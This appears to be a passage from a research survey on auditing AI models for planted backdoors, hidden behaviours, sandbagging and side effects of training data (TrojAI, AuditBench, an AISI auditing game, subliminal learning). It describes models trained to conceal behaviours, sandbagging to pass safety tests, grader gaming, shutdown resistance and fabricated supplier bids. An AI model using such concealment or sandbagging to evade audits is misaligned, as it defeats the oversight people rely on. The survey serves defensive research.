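The linear method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables. But extending the line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, the model's answers to most inputs must be 20*n* times as accurate as the answer the user wants, where *n* is the number of input variables. Suppose a model estimates the tax due from 100 figures, and the tax authority wants to be within $10 on any return. The model must then be within half a cent on nearly all returns, and the true tax must be equally close to a linear function.

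For polynomials of degree *k*, the method uses *k* + 1 points on a line, and the error can grow by a factor on the order of (*nk*²)^*k*. Another method works for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of simple patterns, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain features are present. If all the patterns that matter have large weights, they show up in any sufficiently accurate model, whatever the attacker did. The defender finds them by querying the model, then re-estimates their weights from trusted labelled data.

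The defender has to know what kind of function relates the inputs to the correct labels and how the inputs are distributed. The only thing they have to know about the model is its average accuracy, which they can measure on a small labelled sample. The proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a suitable region, which real tax returns are not. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to the questions people ask a chatbot are close to any of these functions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods could one day work on real models.

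*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) considers a defender with enough resources to train its own model. The attacker sees the defender's model and sends it a batch of questions, which the defender can refuse to answer if they look suspicious. For tasks with a bounded VC dimension, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. For certain other tasks, an attacker can write questions that fool every model that a defender with comparable resources could train. Knowing the distribution of questions doesn't help the defender in those cases, because the attacker's questions look as if they came from it.

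### Training on separate parts of the data

If the bank trains the loan model itself, the danger is that fraudsters have slipped false examples into its records. The bank can limit the damage without knowing which examples are false or how applications are distributed. Christiano and colleagues trace their voting method to defences against this kind of poisoning, such as deep partition aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020).

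Suppose the bank has 100,000 past applications. It divides them into 101 parts, assigning each application by a rule that depends only on that application, and trains a separate model on each part with a fixed random seed. The 101 models then vote on each new application. Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

If 70 models vote to reject an application and 31 to approve it, fraudsters would have to switch 20 votes to change the result. The bank can therefore certify that adding or removing up to 19 training examples could not have changed this decision. In general, if the winning answer has *a* votes and the other has *b*, the decision is safe against fewer than (*a* − *b*)/2 additions and removals. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the new version may belong to a different part, so this decision is safe against up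 to nine alterations.

The certificate applies to one decision at a time. If the models reject an application by 52 votes to 49, that decision is safe against only one added or removed training example. But the certificate also covers applications that contain a trigger, since the bank counts the votes on the application as it arrived.

Unlike the other guarantees, this one requires no cryptographic assumption and no limit on the VC dimension, so in principle it applies to neural networks of any size. But it requires control of the training, so it can't protect against a dishonest company that supplies a finished model. The voting also reduces accuracy, since each of the bank's models learns from only about 990 applications. The developer of a large language model would have to train and run dozens of separate models, each on a small fraction of the data. Even then, an attacker who can publish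 thousands of web pages could change more votes than the certificate allows.

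## How well do auditing methods find what evaluators have planted?

Some backdoors are impossible to find by questioning a model, but many that researchers have built are cruder and leave traces. To measure how well existing methods find them, one team plants a backdoor or some other behaviour in some models, and a second team searches without knowing which models have it or what it is. The first team can score every verdict because it knows what it planted. The searchers may have anything from chat access to the full weights, but usually not the training data.

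### TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. It was meant to help organisations that buy a finished model and want to know whether it contains a backdoor, which the programme calls a trojan. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report, describe a contest with many rounds. Most rounds worked like this:

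1. Evaluators, mainly at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trained a batch of models and put trojans in about half of them.
2. They published some of the models as a reference set, with labels showing which had trojans.
3. Research teams wrote software that takes a model's weights and returns the probability that it has a trojan.
4. The evaluators ran this software on a hidden test set, on machines without internet access.
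5. They kept a second hidden set, the holdout, to check whether teams had tuned their software to the test set by submitting it over and over.

Over the whole programme, the evaluators made 19,264 models, from tiny malware filters to language models with nine billion parameters. The auditors could inspect each model's internals. They also had partial knowledge that a real buyer would rarely have, because they could use the reference set to see what the same process produced with and without a trojan.

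The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis computes statistics for each layer of a model, such as the largest and average weights, and trains a classifier on the reference set to separate clean models from trojaned ones. It doesn't require running the suspect model. Trigger inversion starts with ordinary inputs and adjusts them step by step to find one small change that pushes many inputs towards the same wrong answer. If such a change exists, it may be the trigger.

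At first the scoring penalised confident mistakes so heavily that teams learned to avoid extreme answers. The programme later switched to the probability that a trojaned model gets a higher score than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. One form of weight analysis scored 0.96 on object-detection models from August 2022 but only 0.52 on a new set from February 2023. Trigger inversion scored 0.96 and 0.93 on the same two sets. Reese and colleagues give results for trigger inversion only in the 17 rounds where it worked acceptably, somewhat more than half of the total. The best team scored at least 0.91 in 15 of those 17 rounds.

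Trigger inversion needs a lot of computing power, and it assumes the trigger is small and always looks the same. Some TrojAI triggers broke that assumption by tinting the whole image like a photo filter. Weight analysis is much faster but yields only a probability, whereas trigger inversion can produce the trigger itself as evidence.

Weight analysis also depends on what the searcher knows about a model's origin. Swapping two units in a layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the model's outputs, so models that started from different random weights are hard to compare position by position. One team sorted the weights in each layer before comparing them, which raised its score on some small digit-recognition models from 0.54 to 0.87. Models fine-tuned from the same public model don't have this problem, and the searcher can subtract the original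 weights and study what is left. For one type of model in TrojAI, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 because it discarded the positions.

### What a high score leaves open

A detector that scores 0.93 can still produce mostly false alarms when trojans are rare. Suppose the scores of clean and trojaned models follow two bell curves of equal width. The detector would then catch about 40% of trojaned models at a false positive rate of 1%. If one model in 1,000 on the market had a trojan, compared with about half in TrojAI, a buyer would see about 25 false alarms for every trojan the detector caught.

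In the April 2024 round on language models, several teams scored perfectly, but the test set contained only 12 models. If six of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The triggers were also easy to recover. One was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model fine-tuned on it would supply the other two words when given "mercury". For a later round, the evaluators kept fixed trigger phrases but made the response less predictable. For example, a model might answer the user's question and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product.

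The evaluators had also selected the trojans for strength. A language model qualified for the April 2024 round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker may not need such a reliable trigger. One that works a third of the time is good enough if the attacker can try it repeatedly, and it may take fewer poisoned examples to plant. Reese and colleagues ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models that had failed the 95% requirement. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weak trojans made much less difference, with scores typically dropping by less than 0.05. So weak trojans aren't always much harder to detect, but a detector that scores perfectly on strong trojans may still miss weak ones.

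### Detectors that fit one round

A detector can also do well because its makers have fitted it to one batch of models. To test for this, the evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021, and no team's December detectors generalised well to the February models. But another team's later detectors kept working on older models, which suggests that broader experience helped.

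Several detectors did better on the reference models than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. Among the scores examined, those on the test set were not much better than those on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not worked out the hidden answers through repeated submissions. In a separate analysis, many detectors worked well on a new model design or data source but were very sensitive to changes in training settings, such as the number of passes over the data. A buyer who receives only the finished model may not know those settings.

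Because of this, the programme cut the reference sets over time. Teams had 1,656 labelled models in a 2021 round on sentiment classification, but only 12 in the April 2024 round, and in some cases just one clean and one poisoned model. Most teams adapted, though weight analysis worked less well when references were scarce. One of the more successful methods for this situation was to train several new models to imitate the suspect one, then look for differences between the imitations and the original that suggested a trojan.

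### Trojans that nobody planted

Throughout the programme, detectors flagged clean models. Some of those models may have had flaws that nobody planted. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a model may rely on the grass to recognise cows, and someone could exploit this reliance much as they would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities.

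They took each team's best detector and listed as candidates the clean models that at least half of the teams had called trojaned. The first 12 rounds had 126 candidates among 1,730 clean models, or 7%, and in most rounds the share was between 4% and 14%. The candidates had often received more adversarial training, in which developers train a model on slightly altered inputs that would otherwise fool it. In one round, half of the candidates had been trained on the same one of 11 possible datasets, a set of grocery reviews.

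This doesn't establish that the 126 models had exploitable flaws, since the detectors may have worked badly on models from that dataset. But if a clean model does have such a flaw, TrojAI's scoring counts the alarm as a mistake, even though a buyer would probably want to know about the flaw.

### Finding a hidden behaviour by conversation

A TrojAI detector had to determine whether a model contained a trojan. In AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, the auditing program has to identify a model's hidden behaviour, starting with no labelled examples.

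The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in four ways, producing the 56 models. To plant the behaviour, they trained half of the models on conversations in which an assistant displays it, and the rest on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional AI model called PRISM-4 had displayed it. In the audits, an instruction tells each model that it is PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at first, models trained on documents described their own hidden behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations did so in response to about 9%. A second round of training taught the models to conceal it. Half of them received a milder version that used only examples of good concealment. The other half received a stronger version that also penalised examples of disclosure, which lowered the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

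The auditing program, which runs on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. One set was plain chat, and each of the other 12 added one tool. Another language model judged whether any of the auditing program's ten guesses was right.

| Tools | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
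| Chat and sampling of user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the program gives the model the start of an ordinary text, without the markers that signal a conversation, and the model continues it. With a prefilled answer, the program writes the first words of the model's answer and the model writes the rest. The helper model writes many varied prompts for these tools and collects the results. Without the helper model, the same three tools did no better than plain chat, partly because the auditing program used them poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the program never tried it.

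Sampling user messages means having the model write the user's side of a conversation. This was the best tool for finding one behaviour, a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The program then sent similar messages itself and compared the replies with those to other users. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, whereas plain chat rarely revealed it. The tool worked because the models reproduced part of their training data, which gave the auditor some of the knowledge it had lacked at the start.

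Tools that read or altered the models' activations helped less. They improved results somewhat on the easiest models and made them slightly worse on the models with the stronger concealment training. Steering towards honesty, which adds to the activations a pattern associated with honest answers, made results worse overall. It often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the program wasted time following these up.

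The program sometimes drew the wrong conclusion even from good evidence. One model became more and more cheerful as a conversation went on, and the program mistook this for flattery, even though it had summaries that directly described the growing enthusiasm. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of it, testing a tool on its own can overstate how much it helps an audit.

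### How the planting method changes the score

The 58.0% is an average of very different results. On models trained on documents, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. That implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The gap makes sense because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to produce similar text when asked to continue a document.

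The tools' average success rate followed the same pattern. It was 51.3% on the easiest group, which had document training and milder concealment training, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had conversation training and stronger concealment training. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator who had tested the tools only on the easiest group would have concluded that several work very well.

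Reese and colleagues found a similar effect in the language models from TrojAI's April 2024 round. They trained simple classifiers to recognise from a model's activations when a trojan was about to act. This was easier than searching for an unknown trojan, because they had the triggers. The classifiers scored 0.998 on average when the training data always placed the trojan's response directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The position of the response affected the scores more than the trojan's reliability did.

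How well a later method tested on AuditBench works also depends on how the behaviour was planted. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. This isolates the planted behaviour and greatly improves results on models trained on documents, but does little better than the baseline on models trained on conversations. The same work proposes a black-box method, which compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and a reference model assign to each next word, then exaggerates the differences. This brings out words that the fine-tuned model would otherwise be unlikely to produce. The black-box method performed about as well as the weight method and can work without the original model.

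### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a game to find models that sandbag, meaning they perform below their real ability in tests. A sandbagging model could pass a safety test by seeming unable to help with something dangerous. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, in which false alarms counted, unlike in AuditBench.

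A red team prepared five models. Two of them were sandbagging: they gave weaker answers on some tests unless the input contained a secret signal, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbagging models. The blue team had the weights and a small model they knew to be benign, but no information about how the red team had trained the five models.

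In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. To win outright, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbagging models and 50% or less for the benign ones. Taylor and colleagues think this rule probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence.

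| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests. The red team had trained Cedar to answer like a real but weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Another model, Yew, was a copy of the small benign model that the blue team already had, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so it treated Yew's ordinary mistakes as suspicious. An auditor can raise false alarms when its prior is wrong about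 what kind of model it is testing.

One method did point to Cedar in the first phase. The blue team had trained classifiers to detect signs of deception in the activations, and these gave Cedar unusually high scores across many tests. But harmless habits in other models, such as overusing double negatives, also triggered the classifiers, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

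Training was more effective. The blue team trained a model on one correct solution to a test question and checked whether the model's score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's score rose by a wide margin. Oak was sandbagging on only one test, a set of computer-security challenges, and the blue team ran out of time before trying the method there. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

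Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. An outside auditor usually can't train the model, and may also lack correct solutions to train it on.

The blue team had done better in an earlier trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort. The blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms on three benign ones. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and a single blue team are too few for any statistical guarantee. Even if the five final verdicts were independent, two correct out of five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between 5% and 85%.

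### Are planted behaviours realistic?

All these scores come from behaviours that someone planted deliberately, and a fault that arises by itself may be easier or harder to find. This difference matters least for TrojAI, whose purpose was to catch people who plant trojans. Even there, a real attacker doesn't have to follow the evaluators' rules about how reliable a trigger must be.

Planted behaviours are probably too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they used narrow fine-tuning, which, according to earlier research by Julian Minder and others, changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be spread more thinly. The success of the model-diffing method, which keeps only one direction of change, is consistent with this concern.

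The sandbagging models may also have been too easy to unlock. The red team had made them answer poorly whenever a signal was absent, and training on a single example was enough to undo this. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperformed to pursue some goal might resist such training, for instance by doing well only on tasks that look like training.

In another respect the game may have been too hard. The red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that had to work out when and how to underperform might do so in text that an auditor can read. The deception classifiers might also work better on a model that represented its own behaviour as deceptive, which the red team's models may not have done.

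Researchers plant behaviours partly because natural ones are hard to produce on demand. The TrojAI evaluators tried to produce a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while someone is watching and badly afterwards. They trained models in simple simulated worlds that rewarded this behaviour, but it never emerged by itself. Planting it through the training data was easy. Other vulnerabilities did arise naturally in TrojAI, but nobody has an answer key for them, so the evaluators could list candidates but not score the detectors.

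Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models whose faults were planted in many different ways, since nobody knows which way produces faults most like those of future models. This guards against relying on a tool that works for only one of them.

Failures to find planted behavior are more informative than successes. Cedar shows that careful reading of transcripts doesn't always expose a sandbagging model, and this holds however natural sandbagging turns out to look. The 58.0% from AuditBench doesn't generalize in this way. Taylor and colleagues suggest a compromise for future games: training a model on documents that give it a reason to underperform without showing it how. The evaluators would still know what to look for, but the model would have to find its own way to underperform and might leave the kind of evidence that direct training removes.

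## Can an auditor predict a model's behaviour by reading its training data?

The blue team that cleared Cedar had the model's weights but knew nothing about its training. A company that fine-tunes models for customers, by contrast, can read every example they upload. Egler and colleagues measured how much reading this data helps an auditor, and compared it with questioning the model.

### What reading adds to questioning

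The eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes all started from OpenAI models. The harmful training files followed attacks from earlier research, and their individual examples looked innocent enough to pass a content filter. The auditor was a program running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4. It could use its tools in any order, and it then rated each fine-tune's risk from 0 to 10. It audited every fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 ratings of harmful fine-tunes and 100 of harmless ones per set.

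The table gives each set's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a harmful fine-tune gets a higher rating than a harmless one.

| What the auditor could use | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| Standard test of 330 harmful requests | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| Fine-tuning file | 0.849 | 23.1% |
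| File and questions | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| File, questions and standard test | 0.849 | 35.6% |
| File, questions and tailored test | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole file | 0.811 | 4.2% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 0.811 | 56.2% |

Reading the file worked better than either kind of questioning, but an auditor that could also question the model freely did worse than one with the file alone. Harmful models often answer plain questions safely, which may have reassured the auditor. Extra tools also raised the ratings of some harmless models.

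The set of tools with the best AUROC did not have the best detection rate. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, whereas a provider with thousands of customers can only use thresholds that cause few false alarms. The detection rates in the last column are also unstable, because they are measured at a threshold that allows only one false alarm. Adding the ability to run code raised detection from 4.2% to 56.2% in that column, but it made little difference at a 5% false positive rate, where the same two sets of tools detected 59.5% and 60.1%.

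### Finding the right question in the file

The file matters because the auditor can use it to tailor tests. One harmful file paired an unusual system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) with harmless answers. The auditor put the same prompt in front of harmful requests, and the model complied. In another file, the auditor noticed a marker string and added it to its test requests, and the model stopped refusing. Similarly, the auditing program in AuditBench got models to reproduce parts of their training data and used these to choose its questions.

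The auditor viewed one example at a time, and a typical audit lasted about 20 steps. In one file, only 1% of the examples were harmful, so someone who reads 20 at random will miss all the harmful ones 82% of the time. The auditor caught this attack when it could use other models to summarise the whole file in pieces.

Combining audits also helped. A single audit using only the file and free-form questions detected 5.6% of harmful fine-tunes at a threshold that produced no false alarms. When a lead auditor reviewed ten such audits and could investigate further, the detection rate rose to 49.4%.

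Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. After fine-tuning on texts in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, a model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. Even ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues labelled these files harmless because nobody had designed them as attacks, but the auditor rated how the resulting models behaved. TrojAI's evaluators had the same difficulty with flaws that nobody had planted.

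The detection rates apply to known attacks by customers who weren't trying to fool this auditor. A customer could add examples meant to distract or persuade it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also assumed the model was harmless before fine-tuning. Reading a customer's fine-tuning file can't reveal anything that entered the model earlier, such as a small amount of poison in its pre-training data.

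### Narrow data with broad effects

In most of these attacks, the file contains a clue to the later misbehaviour, such as a cipher or a strange prompt. Other files change a model in ways that none of their examples demonstrate.

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned language models on code with security holes. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A forum summary, *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment*, explains that the assistant in the training data added the holes without being asked and without mentioning them, which looks malicious. The researchers made a second dataset in which users requested insecure code for teaching, and the effect disappeared. An auditor who looked only at the code could easily confuse the two datasets. Egler and colleagues included one dataset of each kind, using the one with unrequested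 holes as an attack and the one with teaching requests as a harmless dataset.

Now that researchers know about this effect, insecure code is an obvious warning sign, but other cases are less obvious. Some of the same researchers found that training on outdated names for birds led a model to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. One theory is that training selects a persona, the kind of character who would plausibly write such answers, and the model then adopts that persona on other subjects too. Other researchers attribute the effect to ordinary learning from the data or to the geometry of the model's internal representations. Each theory suggests a different way to predict side effects, but researchers have had few cases to test them on. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists only 90 such datasets from five earlier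 studies.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is harder still to foresee. Alex Cloud and others described it in 2025, using an experiment like this:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
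4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model often names cats, although someone who read its whole training file would find only numbers. Egler and colleagues tested eight attacks, one of which used numbers from a misaligned teacher model, and their auditor detected that one least often. When it did detect the attack, it had often guessed that the instruction to give "just the numbers" was a way around the model's safeguards, and it used that phrase to obtain harmful replies.

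In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether the effect depends on how the student is trained. Most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the change. The number r is called the rank. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only 64,000.

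Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained student models on 10,000 sequences at many LoRA ranks. Subliminal learning was strongest at middle ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. One student that had learned to prefer wolves named them 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, and 13% with no system prompt. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

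Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, the size of each training step, at every rank. When Feng, Springer and colleagues used the best learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small file many times did not have the same effect as adding new sequences.

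*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also found that fully fine-tuned students produced cats more often than the original model. The effect on its students' answers was only a little weaker at LoRA rank 256 than at rank 8.

The two sides agree that full fine-tuning on a small file transfers little or nothing, at least for these simple preferences. The results with 500,000 sequences show that LoRA isn't necessary for transfer, so an auditor can't dismiss the risk just because a developer trains all the weights. The same file can be nearly harmless with one training method and change the model a great deal with another. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that audits of machine-written data consider how developers will use the data.

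Their explanation is that the hidden preference is a simple change to the model, and that regularization, meaning any technique that limits how freely training can change a model, favours simple changes. When they penalised large changes to the weights, high-rank students that had barely picked up the preference acquired it strongly. This is awkward for developers, because one proposed defence against emergent misalignment is to penalise departures from the original model's outputs, and that penalty could also strengthen a hidden preference.

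An auditor who tests for such traits can also miss them by asking too directly. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen", the model's name, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

Reading training data can sometimes reveal a model's preference even after the data has been filtered. In a related method called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a certain preference answers ordinary instructions, and a language model filters out answers that hint at it. Students trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the preference, even if they are built on a different model. Follow-up work found that these answers kept subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify by reading.

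### Thousands of surprising datasets

Ye and colleagues wanted to produce enough side effects to study them systematically. They chose eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and talking like someone from the nineteenth century. They searched for files of about 150 questions and answers that would cause one of these behaviours but read like ordinary training data and give a reader no reason to expect the effect.

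One of the four search methods imitates evolution. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and the software generates the datasets, fine-tunes a small model on each and scores the results. It keeps the best descriptions, makes small changes to them and repeats the process. Another method trains a language model to rewrite real training examples so that they push the small model towards the target behaviour. The other two adapt phantom transfer and a similar technique that selects examples from existing data.

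The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets. Ye and colleagues checked them with a stronger language model that had played no part in the search. It scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 75 to 96 test questions for each behaviour. A dataset passed if its average score was above the 95% confidence interval for the original model and at least three answers showed the behaviour. Of the candidates, 6,575 (72%) passed.

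This final check tested only whether the effect was real, so predictable effects could pass too. Ye and colleagues asked three language models to choose each dataset's target behaviour from a list. All three were wrong for 20% of the datasets, so many of the other 80% had effects that at least one model could predict. One of the hard datasets contained everyday questions that had nothing to do with distress, but the model fine-tuned on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

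They also tested human readers. Twenty-one machine learning researchers each read several of 64 selected datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset caused. The readers saw ten examples from each dataset at first and could open the rest.

| | Chance | Researchers | Best language model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named any behaviour the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Named the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

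Chance is as high as 50% in the first row because most datasets caused several behaviours. Ye and colleagues discovered this after the study and changed the scoring to allow for it, which makes the 86% look better than it is. About two thirds of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer without reading the data would have scored about 67%, higher than the researchers. The language model usually gave that answer too when it missed the target behaviour. Its 57% on target behaviours is better evidence that it could predict something from the data.

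The researchers and the language model had a slightly different task from an auditor's. They had a list of eight behaviours, which made the task easier, and an auditor with a customer's file has no such list. But the search had favoured datasets that were hard for language models to predict, so ordinary files may be easier. The researchers also spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset. The scores therefore don't measure how often a careful reader would foresee the side effects of a typical fine-tuning file.

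Many of the effects were small, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues retrained on the same dataset. An auditor can't reliably predict a result that varies between training runs, but might be able to estimate how likely it is.

### A side effect in a released model

The problem also arises outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that part of the previous model's training, for Opus 4.7, focused on business skills and on holding its own against adversarial AI agents. Anthropic discovered that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8.

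Removing this training had a drawback. In a simulated vending-machine business run by the company Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 did not repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct, but it was less successful because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is not a controlled test. Anthropic does not say how large the training's effect on honesty was or how it traced the dishonesty to the training. Ye and colleagues say that the source was a dataset that looked like ordinary training data and that the effect came to light after Opus 4.7's release, but Anthropic mentions neither point in its explanation of the episode.

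A later model, Claude Opus 5, set a record average balance of $11,182 in Andon Labs' simulation while fabricating bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechRepublic doesn't link the fabrication to any training data, so it may have a different cause. Even so, a developer that has removed one source of dishonesty still has to test the next model for dishonesty.

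Anthropic also reads training records to decide what to test. For Opus 4.8, it sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. Another model summarised the transcripts, and researchers reviewed the summaries. In roughly 0.1% of the training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose.

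An auditor might predict from this that Opus 4.8 would make more false claims of success, but in Anthropic's tests it made fewer than earlier models. Anthropic also had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review the assessment. Mythos Preview pointed out that the assessment had no test specifically for attempts to game the training process, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. Reading the transcripts gave Anthropic a reasonable suspicion that its tests did not fully confirm or rule out.

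### Predicting the effect before training

If people can't see a pattern in the data, the model's own activations may still reveal it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call the task of predicting such effects before training Data2Behavior. Their method needs white-box access to the original model:

1. Run the original model on each of the n training examples and record its activations in every layer at the last token. Average them to get h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ for each layer.
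2. Ask the model a test question, such as which animal it likes best. While it answers, replace the activations a in each layer with a + αh, where α controls the strength of the change.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the answer shows the behaviour.

Averaging cancels much of what differs between examples and keeps what they share, including patterns too faint to notice in any single example. Adding the average back is meant to imitate the effect of training on the file.

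The test used four files, each designed to create one preference without mentioning it. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B gave the answer matching each preference.

| Favourite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

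A keyword search and a reading by the language model GPT-4o found no sign of bias in any of the files, so the method picks up something that reading misses. It predicted the right direction for three of the four preferences and came close to the size of the change for two. It predicted a modest rise for Reagan, but training produced a near-total preference for him. It predicted a rise for New York, but the model almost stopped naming it. Fine-tuning on a comparison file without the bias had the same effect, so the drop probably had little to do with the hidden preference.

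The choice of α is another weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but an auditor who doesn't know the true outcome would need another way to choose. In a separate test on the Reagan file, the predictions fell from around 20% at α = 2 to below 12% at α = 3, where the model's text began to break down. The files also consisted entirely of biased examples, and a mixture of biased and ordinary ones would be harder to predict from.

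Their safety tests show that a plausible reading of the training data can mislead. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.8% of attack prompts. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised this to 45.4%, and fine-tuning on *secure* code raised it to 47.9%. The difference between the two fine-tuned models may be due to chance, but most readers would have expected only the insecure code to raise the rate. The method predicted about 45% for both.

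Predicting a model's behaviour before training saves little time when the file is small. For the panda file, the method took about seven and a half minutes on one processor, and fine-tuning the model took 42 minutes. A provider that will fine-tune the model for a customer anyway can test the fine-tuned model before releasing it, as Egler and colleagues did. Prediction is more useful to a developer who has to choose among many candidate datasets or faces a long and expensive training run.

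Both approaches can measure only behaviours that someone thinks to test. The panda prediction required a question about animals, and a developer who trains a model in business skills may not think to check its honesty.

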